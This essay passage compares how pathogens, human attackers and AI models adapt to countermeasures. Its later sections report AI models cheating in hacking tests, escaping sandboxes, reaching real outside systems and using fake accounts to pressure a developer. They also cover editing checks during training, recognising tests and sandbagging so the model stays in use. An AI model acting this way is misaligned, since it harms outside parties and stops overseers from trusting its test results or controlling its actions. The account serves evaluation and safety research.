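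Even so, these variants have not become a public health problem. *Global Perspectives on the Hepatitis B Vaccination* reports that in Taiwan, their share of infections in children who carried the virus rose from 7.8% to around 20% during the first 15 years of mass vaccination, with no substantial increase over the last decade. One variant that caused disease in unvaccinated chimpanzees could not infect vaccinated ones. Kennedy and Read suggest that the variants may grow or spread poorly, or may evade only the antibodies of the person in whom they evolved.

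*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, or pneumococcus, has more than 90 types of outer capsule, and the first American vaccine for children covered seven. Bacteria with other capsules then became more common, which biologists call serotype replacement. Kennedy and Read don't count this as resistance, because the vaccine still works against the types it targets. But *Vaccine Escape Recombinants Emerge after Pneumococcal Vaccination in the United States* (Brueggemann, Pai and colleagues, 2007) also describes bacteria from a lineage the vaccine had covered that had switched to a capsule it didn't cover. They had acquired the new capsule genes from another strain, apparently in a single exchange that also brought genes associated with penicillin resistance. The change of capsule removed the target of every antibody against the old one at once, regardless of how many there were.

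Brueggemann and colleagues counted three of these strains in 2003, two in 2004 and 32 in 2005. Some of the increase may reflect wider testing, since they analysed only children's samples in the first two years and added adults' samples in the third.

Most replacement seems to need no new exchange of genes. In *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, Assad, La and colleagues (2026) sequenced 2,401 samples collected from French children between 2002 and 2023. They attributed 82% of the change in the bacteria children carried to shifts in capsule type within existing lineages, and found that several successful combinations of lineage and capsule had been present at low levels before vaccination. The replacements were evidently less dangerous on the whole, because invasive disease, in which the bacteria reach the blood or the fluid around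 the brain, fell from 4.8 to 2.9 cases per 100,000 children while the share of children carrying pneumococcus stayed roughly the same.

Health services replaced the original whooping cough vaccine, which contained whole dead bacteria, with an acellular vaccine that has fewer side effects. The acellular vaccine contains only a few of the bacteria's proteins and may not prevent infection or transmission. Strains that no longer made one of those proteins then became more common in several countries. They are found more than twice as often in vaccinated patients as in unvaccinated ones, according to Kennedy and Read's 2018 review. Researchers still disagree about whether these strains contributed to whooping cough's return, which fading immunity alone might explain.

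Kim and Shim (2026), in *Breakthrough infections and incomplete vaccine efficacy drive pathogen immune escape*, used a model of whooping cough to examine when a weak vaccine makes escape more likely. If a vaccine did little to prevent infection or symptoms, vaccinating everyone could double their index of escape pressure, because they assumed that an infection in a vaccinated person adds twice as much to the index as one in an unvaccinated person. With their default vaccine, which prevents 40% of infections and 85% of symptoms in people who still get infected, more vaccination always reduced escape pressure.

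These cases fit Kennedy and Read's explanation, but there are few of them, and it is easier to find a missing feature after a vaccine has failed. One of their 2017 examples has also become less convincing. They attributed the failure of a vaccine for farmed fish to mutations that removed the bacterium's flagellum, the tail it swims with, but their 2018 review reports mixed experimental evidence on whether bacteria without one resist the vaccine. Hepatitis B suggests that escape is possible when a vaccine lacks one of the features, but won't necessarily succeed.

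A better test would be to rate vaccines before anyone knows which will fail. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, Kennedy and Read (2020) proposed doing this with samples that trials were already collecting. Researchers could count the separate sites that a volunteer's antibodies recognise, measure how much virus vaccinated people carry, and look for genetic differences between viruses from vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Kennedy and Read added a third protective feature, coverage of every type already in circulation, which the pneumococcal vaccine lacked.

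### HIV treatment with one drug and with several

Changes in HIV treatment show how much a better countermeasure can slow resistance. According to *The clarifying role of time series data*, a patient's chance of developing drug resistance during a year of treatment fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s. If the risk stayed constant throughout treatment, half of patients would develop resistance within about five months at the first rate and after more than six and a half years at the second.

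This is partly because doctors now combine drugs, which works as long as the patient keeps taking them all. The individual drugs have also improved, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the gain came from combining them.

Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, analysed 6,717 HIV sequences from patients treated between 1989 and 2013. Several resistant variants can spread through a patient's virus population together when resistance mutations arise often, but one tends to take over alone when they are rare. Feder and colleagues found that more effective treatments shifted the pattern towards single variants, as one would expect if mutations that overcome these treatments arise less often.

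### COVID-19 antibodies and influenza

Antibody treatments for COVID-19 failed much sooner. Bamlanivimab is a monoclonal antibody, a drug made of identical copies of one antibody. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it emergency authorisation in November 2020, and on 16 April 2021 withdrew permission to use it alone. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* cites a sustained increase in resistant variants, which raised the risk that treatment would fail. CGS Medicare's *COVID-19 Update* (2021) shows that American public insurance covered the drug by itself from 10 November to 16 April, a little over five months. By mid-March, about 20% of variants in the United States were likely to be resistant, up from 5%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA limits emergency use of Eli Lilly COVID-19 antibody drug*.

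Doctors could still use bamlanivimab with a second antibody. That combination lasted longer, but the FDA restricted it too in January 2022, after the Omicron variant became dominant. Both antibodies attach to the virus's spike protein, so a variant with enough changes to that protein could evade both. Kennedy and Read had warned in November 2020 that many COVID-19 vaccines might fail together for the same reason.

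Only a small share of infected people received the antibody, so the resistant variants most likely spread for other reasons and happened to evade it. These five months therefore probably don't measure how fast the virus adapted to the antibody. A countermeasure can fail because its target was already changing, even if the countermeasure had almost no influence on that change.

Influenza is the standard example. People who recover from influenza have antibodies against the strain that infected them, which favours variants those antibodies recognise poorly. This would happen even without a vaccine. Manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly to keep up, so Kennedy and Read mark influenza separately in their chart of vaccine failures. Vaccination may still add to the pressure, and *Vaccination accelerates the race of influenza virus against collective immunity* (2026) argues that it speeds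 up the virus's evolution. To measure influenza's response to vaccination, researchers would need to know how quickly the virus would have changed without it.

Influenza is much harder to vaccinate against than measles because its proteins can change more without ceasing to work. A high mutation rate doesn't explain the difference, since measles virus mutates about as fast as other viruses of its kind. How long protection lasts also depends on the countermeasure. Measles virus has never escaped the vaccine, but it can escape a single antibody in a laboratory. As with the fungicides, a failure time applies to a particular hazard and countermeasure, so "five months" describes one antibody against one changing virus, not coronaviruses in general.

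### Many targets against an opponent that studies them

Vaccines with many targets work well against blind mutation partly because a pathogen can't develop an escape from each target separately and combine them later. An opponent that plans might be able to do this. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating each one. If an attempt must defeat all three at once, only one in a billion will succeed. But an opponent that can test the safeguards separately needs about 1,000 attempts for each, or 3,000 in total, and can then combine the three solutions. Adding a fourth safeguard would make blind success 1,000 times rarer, but this opponent would need only about 1,000 more attempts.

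An opponent can work on the safeguards separately in this way only if it can tell which one stopped each attempt. Defenders can therefore preserve some of the benefit of multiple safeguards by revealing less about why an attempt failed. They can also vary the safeguards between systems, much as antibodies vary between people, so that studying one system doesn't fully prepare an opponent for the next.

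A planning opponent can also look for a weakness that the safeguards share. Pneumococcus escaped through one by chance when a single genetic exchange replaced its whole capsule. An opponent that understood the vaccine would have tried replacing the capsule first. The number of safeguards is therefore a poor guide to their strength unless the defender has also looked for a single change that would defeat them all.

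The most durable targets may be those that an opponent can't change without losing something it needs. Measles virus seems to be limited in this way because many changes to its surface proteins stop them from working. More intelligence would help an opponent find any changes it could make without such a loss, but would not create more of them. Nobody can tell from vaccine records how long an intelligent opponent's search would take, because pathogens evolve without any understanding of the immune system.

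## How fast human opponents adapt

Unlike pathogens, human attackers study the defences they face, so their history can show how deliberate adaptation works. That history is much less well documented, because attackers and defenders both keep secrets, but risk analysts have worked out in some detail what changes when a hazard can respond to a defence on purpose.

### Floods and thieves

Suppose a company owns two identical warehouses and can afford to protect only one of them completely. The next flood is equally likely to hit either and would do £10 million of damage to an unprotected one, so protecting one halves the expected damage to £5 million. If the threat is instead a thief who would take £10 million of stock and can see which warehouse has guards, the thief goes to the other one, and the expected loss is still £10 million.

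If the company could instead spend the same money on halving the loss at both sites, the expected loss would be £5 million from either the flood or the thief. That is the same as before for the flood, but £5 million less for the thief.

Real thieves fall somewhere between the two. On the Newcastle estate, Allatt first estimated that about 70 offences moved elsewhere for every 99 burglaries the locks prevented. If 70% of the thieves who would have chosen the guarded warehouse moved to the other one and the rest gave up, the expected loss would be £8.5 million.

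Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors, usually multiplies three numbers: the probability of an event, the probability that it gets past the defences, and the damage if it does. The probability of a flood is estimated from past records and doesn't change when a warehouse is guarded, whereas guarding one warehouse changes the probability that the thief will try to rob it and the probability that he will try the other.

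Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an estimate of attack likelihood can become wrong because the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He then chooses the middle one, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might instead copy the experts' first choice, which would make their prediction come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

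Past success rates can mislead a defender even if the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, although type B is easier for both skilled and unskilled attackers. The overall rates hide this because skilled attackers made most of the A attempts and unskilled attackers made nearly all of the B attempts. The skilled group succeeded in 50% of its A attempts and ten of its 11 B attempts, while the unskilled group succeeded in 5% of its A attempts and 10% of its B attempts. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushed both groups to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

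### The dispute over bioterrorism risk assessment

These arguments grew out of a dispute over how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked biological threats in 2006. DHS used a computer model in which experts supplied the probability of each decision a terrorist might make. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, reviewed the model in 2008 and objected that it treated terrorists' decisions purely as random events, as an analyst would treat a natural disaster. The committee wanted the probabilities to be derived from an analysis of what terrorists want and what defences they can see, rather than assumed. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults.

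Replying to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when choosing probabilities. DHS also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm, which even the US government couldn't always predict after a decade of work on such models. DHS had specialists polled and reported that they considered expert probabilities a reasonable or, at worst, debatable method. A simpler method that DHS ran alongside the main model agreed with 75% to 80% of its rankings, but both could still be wrong about how terrorists choose.

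Brown had served on the committee. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), he and Cox answer that experts can't account for information that only the attacker has. Barry Ezell, a risk analyst who had helped poll the specialists for DHS, complained that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real terrorism risks. Brown and Cox reply that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. That is true, but it doesn't show how often the usual formula goes wrong in practice.

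Their main example shows how much the attacker's information can matter. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success or B with a 60% chance, and success would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on B, which cuts the deaths from B to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and ignores how the defender spends the money, but he may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The table follows from these figures.

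| What the attacker can find out | Chance of an attack | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths if the defender concentrates on B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 100% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 72% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker uses B if his research shows that it will work and otherwise risks using A. In the third row, he uses A if it will work, B if only B will, and otherwise does not attack.

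Concentrating on B is the better choice only against an attacker who can't find out anything. A defender who doesn't know which row applies has no single probability of attack to put into the formula. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here means splitting the budget. That limits expected deaths to 144,000, but if the attacker knows nothing, it results in 60,000 more expected deaths than concentrating on B. DHS's complaint about all-knowing attackers is in effect an objection to accepting those extra deaths to guard against an opponent who may not exist.

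Brown and Cox say the last row has the lowest risk because a well-informed attacker sometimes decides not to attack. But he calls off only attacks that would have failed, so successful attacks are as common as in the second row. Their broader point about deterrence is more convincing. A defender may prevent an attack by credibly showing that it would fail, but cannot deter a natural hazard such as a flood.

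### Guided weapons and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced some of the few publicly available figures on how quickly human opponents respond to each other. Satellite-guided weapons steer by signals from systems such as GPS, and jammers on the ground can drown out those signals. For the side that fires it, such a weapon is a countermeasure against the enemy's forces, and the jamming is the enemy's adaptation.

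In May 2024, The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments of American weapons, including GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells. More than 50% of the Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the figure fell below 10% over the next several months, and Ukraine stopped using them. The assessments attributed the drop to Russian jamming, with the caveats that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed.

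*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024), written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, describes a steeper fall in accuracy, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, or a halving about every 12 days. Patt took the figures from Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. If the Post's "several months" means four, its fall from 50% to 10% would mean a halving about every seven weeks. Both accounts describe a near-complete failure within months, but the fall in Patt's account is about four times as fast.

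Ukraine began using guided bombs called JDAMs in February 2023, and their success rate dropped within weeks. The United States and the manufacturers supplied a more jam-resistant version in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached a low in July. The rate was still above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs. Recording only the date of the first successful jamming would make the JDAM look as short-lived as Excalibur.

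Some weapons were less affected by jamming. Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, is less vulnerable because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukraine's commanders asked for old unguided rockets, which are less accurate but have no signal to jam. Another American bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90% of the time. However, Ukraine first received it in November 2023 and finished its assessments the following April, so that figure covers five months at most. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to lose effectiveness within a year.

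Ukraine also jams Russian guided bombs, but the bombs have recently been getting more accurate. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports an analysis of satellite images by Ukrainian journalists. They counted craters outside open fields, where a bomb is more likely to have hit a target. In a June 2025 image of one part of the front, 285 of 704 craters were outside fields, 1.3 times the 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On another part of the front, between May and July 2026, the number outside fields was between nearly 2 and 3.5 times what would be expected at random.

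The journalists attribute the improvement to antennas that resist jamming. Reports in March 2024 described Russian bombs with eight-element antennas instead of four-element ones, and 12-element versions turned up in April 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia has since begun mass production of a 16-element version. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, perhaps because Ukraine's jamming was catching up. The journalists compared two different places and don't know what the crews were aiming at, so differences in what lay outside the fields could account for some of the change.

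### Secrecy and selective reporting

These figures are less reliable than most of the biological ones. Nobody outside the two armies has a full list of when each weapon stopped working, comparable to Stennett and colleagues' list of antibiotics. Leaked American documents made the jamming of JDAMs public, as RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes. An army has good reason to keep quiet about jammers that work well, so that the enemy goes on wasting weapons, and it also has reason to hide the jammers that don't work.

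The people who do talk usually want something. Ukraine wrote its assessments partly to persuade the United States and the manufacturers to improve the weapons. Patt was urging Congress to let the American armed forces update software faster, and chose examples that supported that case. One Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had made the HIMARS rocket launcher "completely ineffective". The same article says that Ukraine still considers the rockets effective, although jamming can make them miss by 50 feet or more. An American defence official, by contrast, said that fixes sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

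### What human opponents do differently

Human opponents often defeat a countermeasure within weeks or months, but microbes such as Baym's *E. coli* can be just as fast. People can also take longer. The first reports of Russia's 12-element antennas on these bombs came 13 months after the first reports of its eight-element ones. A failure after six weeks could therefore come from evolution or from planning, and telling them apart in a threat model requires evidence other than speed.

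One difference between human opponents and bacteria is how they change targets. After vaccination, some types of pneumococcus replaced others, which looks like the thief moving to a second warehouse when the first is guarded. But the replacement took many bacterial generations, and the suppressed bacteria didn't move to a new target. The thief can move as soon as he sees the guards, before he has lost anything.

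People can also copy a method from a description and adapt it to a different target, whereas a resistance gene can spread only if the DNA itself reaches another bacterium. A senior Ukrainian official told the Post that Russia was certainly sharing its lessons with China, and that China was watching the war anyway. A countermeasure that has failed in one place may therefore fail on its first use elsewhere.

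Preparation makes human adaptation look faster than it is. Russia had invested in jamming for years before American guided weapons reached Ukraine, so the six weeks in Patt's testimony measure only how long it took to use and adjust equipment it largely had already. The time Russia took to develop and manufacture the antennas may be a better guide to how long a planning opponent needs when it has no countermeasure ready. How a force is organised also matters. Patt reports that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieve about 50% efficiency with their drones, while units that wait for companies to make changes struggle to reach 20%.

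An opponent that has prepared can also wait. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when his chance of success is above some threshold. The more patient he is, the fewer attacks the defender sees and the larger the share that succeeds. Bacteria can't save a resistance mutation for a better moment, so a long period without resistance is at least some evidence that a drug is hard to resist. But a long period without attacks may mean only that a patient opponent is waiting.

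People can also pretend to comply. A factory that breaks safety rules can clean up for an inspector's visit and start breaking them again the next day. Its manager only needs to know the date of the visit, whereas barnyard grass and Ofria's organisms needed many rounds of selection to pass inspection. This deception is hard to count because it looks like compliance when it succeeds. Inspectors can estimate how common it is by comparing the results of announced and surprise visits, provided nobody at the factory can tell when a surprise visit is coming.

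## What tests of AI systems show about adaptation

Unlike a factory inspector, researchers who test AI models can run the same model thousands of times on one task, change a single detail between runs, and often read the reasoning that the model writes as it works. The results can still be hard to interpret, because an AI product can get past a countermeasure in four ways, and only one happens inside the model while it is working.

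### Four sources of adaptation

Training could undermine a developer's rule that a coding assistant must not edit the automatic checks that grade its work. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that pass the checks, so if a few attempts pass because the model edited the checks, and nobody notices, training will make such edits more common. This can happen without the model planning it, as with the programs that GenProg evolved.

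Removing examples of test awareness may not prevent it either. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which researchers first removed every example where the model showed awareness of being tested. The model's awareness still rose during training. The speaker expects the same at any company that trains models with reinforcement learning.

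The finished model can also get around the rule during a single task, by trying one route after another until something works.

Developers contribute to adaptation when they compare versions of a model and keep the one that does best in safety tests. This mostly helps the defence. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in a safety document, the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, that all the severe incidents it observed with that model involved earlier versions, from before it made some of its most effective changes to training. But developers can judge versions only by the behaviour they detect. If two versions edit the checks equally often and one leaves clearer traces, the developer will probably release the other, just as weeders left the barnyard grass that looked most like rice.

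The fourth source is people. Users who want the assistant to break the rule can try different requests and tell one another what works.

A defender who discovers edited checks therefore needs to know whether the behaviour came from training or from a user's request. Banning the user won't change what the model learned in training, and a user who has found a persuasive request can keep using it after the reward is corrected.

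### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how models search for a way around obstacles within a task. The study defines cheating as an action that is outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, and that aims to reach the goal through a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The tasks came from AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers.

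AISI used another language model to review the full record of each attempt. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating they had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

Every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked computers that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer. Models often used several methods across the tests, and sometimes more than one in a single attempt.

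More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. AISI concludes that how a company trains its model matters a great deal, not just how capable the model is. This counts against any scale that automatically rates more capable systems as more likely to work around rules. However, actual cheating could rise with capability even if detected cheating does not. Suppose the monitor catches both a weak model and a strong one cheating in 10% of attempts. If it detects 90% of the weak model's cheating but only half of the strong model's, the true rates are 11% and 20%.

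In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for other ways to get the flag. It eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

This is adaptation within a single task, and it is much better directed than mutation, because the model can use the result of each failed attempt to choose the next. It isn't necessarily deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief. A model can try many routes to a flag without regard for what the testers believe. AISI likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

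The models' own accounts don't settle the question. When AISI asked them about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it, which may have been a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, but this may not have been concealment. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, decides how much reasoning to write and rarely wrote any for these actions. In some other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Ignorance can't explain those cases, but a person can knowingly break a rule without hiding it. Better evidence of deception would be a model that hid its cheating only where it expected someone to look.

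AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 came closer to that. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Using them was deception of the developer, because fake accounts work only by misleading the person who reads them. It doesn't follow that the model was also deceiving its testers, or that it had any goal beyond getting the flag they had asked for.

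### Consistent aims and inconsistent mistakes

If a model's failures come from a stable goal of its own, they should mostly point in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. In the invented examples below, the right answer is 10 and each model answers twice.

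| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 and 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 and 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The model in the top row is reliably wrong in the same way, as a system with the wrong goal might be. The model in the middle row makes errors of the same size, but in no consistent direction.

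Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to programming tasks and to multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. For the programming tasks, they recorded which automatic checks the model's code passed. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. In most experiments they collected at least 30 samples for each question.

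The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. This could be simply because harder questions take longer, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but inconsistency made up a substantially larger share of their error.

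Larger versions of Qwen3 were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 50 to 10 while variance falls from 50 to 20, total error drops from 100 to 30, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

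In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Based on these results, the researchers expect AI failures to resemble accidents. If they are right, many such failures belong near the passive end of a threat model. Testers could estimate how often they occur, and redundancy would help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance contribute equally to the error at first, averaging ten answers reduces error-incoherence from 50% to about 9%. But averaging usually isn't possible when an agent deletes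 a file or sends a payment, because the first attempt already takes effect.

The results are also less reassuring than they look, partly because the models tested are old by the standards of the field. All of them date from 2025, and Anthropic alone has released many since, most recently the two announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Newer models can also work on a task for much longer, which would produce more incoherence if the trend continues, or less if they have become better at correcting their own mistakes.

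The method also needs a correct answer to compare against. Open-ended safety questions have none, so Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not whether they leaned towards a wrong goal. They believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing to a meaningful extent. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if training does reward the wrong thing, as when a model is rewarded for editing the checks on its own code.

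Varied actions can also serve a constant aim. A burglar who tries a different window every night would seem incoherent to someone who recorded only the windows. The models AISI tested cheated in many different ways, but generally to get the same flag. A low consistency score on one measurement therefore doesn't rule out a consistent purpose on another.

Finally, an attacker can exploit a model's inconsistent faults by repeating an attempt and keeping the result that suits them, much as selection preserves beneficial random mutations. A fault that occurs at random in one attempt out of 100 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

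### Open doors in a sandbox

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when the isolation is faulty. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but go on to misbehave much less often than earlier models did.

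*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, probably Siren. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much, but both rates are less than a tenth of Mythos 5's. These rates cover only the use of outside credentials or files, so models could still reach outside the sandbox fairly often while rarely using what they find.

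"Escape" can cover behaviour of very different seriousness. In the online discussion *Is Mythos good at cyber*, one commenter notes that Mythos Preview sometimes got onto the internet from sandboxes that should have blocked access, and gained extra permissions inside its training environment. But as far as the commenter knew, it never ran code on Anthropic's systems outside the sandbox.

Siren also provides a clue about motive. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often after simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to them. A model determined to get out would have no reason to stop when told the rules. Much of the behaviour therefore looks like models eagerly using whatever is within reach to do their tasks, although a model might also behave better if it took the explanation as a sign of monitoring.

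### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests than other recent Claude models, which is a problem for all these results. For its system card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity during an automated safety audit. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. According to results quoted by the blogger cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

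We can estimate how much suspicion could distort the sandbox figures. Let q be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, and suppose, as a worst case, that it always behaves well when it does. If the measured rate of misuse is 3.1%, the rate in the remaining scenarios, where it suspects nothing, is

3.1% / (1 − q)

With q at 43%, this is 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. Assuming suspicion had no effect on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios for suspicion to explain the whole improvement. That is a high share, but perhaps not an impossible one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it, and the 43% and 96% come from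 different tests than the 3.1%. The calculation shows only that the sandbox figures can't establish how much the model's behaviour improved in ordinary use.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested.

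Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. In each case, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful. So cheema has a fair complaint that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of test awareness.

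One way to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to suppress the internal activity associated with that recognition. Doing so made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often but had little effect on misbehaviour in another model.

A model could also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models could do this when told to. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for unprompted sandbagging and found no models that wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently.

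*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a more worrying result from an evaluation of Muse Spark, a model made by Meta. In its written reasoning, the model named Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI systems, and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps set to tempt it. It also acted covertly, and underperformed so that its developer would keep it in use. Of these results, this is the closest to how a planning opponent would behave, because the model was responding to what the testers would do with its score. One evaluation can't show how often this happens, but the behaviour is hard to describe as just inconsistency.

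The incidents in cybersecurity tests have made Anthropic somewhat less confident as well, and it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Is the model only continuing a story?

Some critics think that such tests reveal more about fiction than about AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that language models appear to deceive and blackmail largely because they are good at continuing a story. Models learn from text that people wrote, and people in stories deceive one another when deception makes sense. Boudry cites the researcher Séb Krier, who points out that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare its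 love in a romance.

This objection is strongest for tests with a dramatic plot, such as one in which a model learns that its developers will replace it and happens to find an embarrassing secret about one of them. It is much weaker for Siren, whose tasks are routine. AISI's cybersecurity tasks fall in between. They have explicit rules and no rogue AI, but they cast the model as a hacker, and hackers in stories find ingenious ways to break in.

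The real incidents also give the objection some support. After finding the first cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as the four already known, all of which came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. This suggests that the setting contributed heavily to the behaviour. If Claude had been looking for a way out wherever it worked, the search should have found incidents in other kinds of task, unless it missed them.

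But whether the model is playing a part makes little difference to the people it harms. If it finds an unknown software flaw while playing a hacker, the defender still has to repair the flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts this disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's own review.

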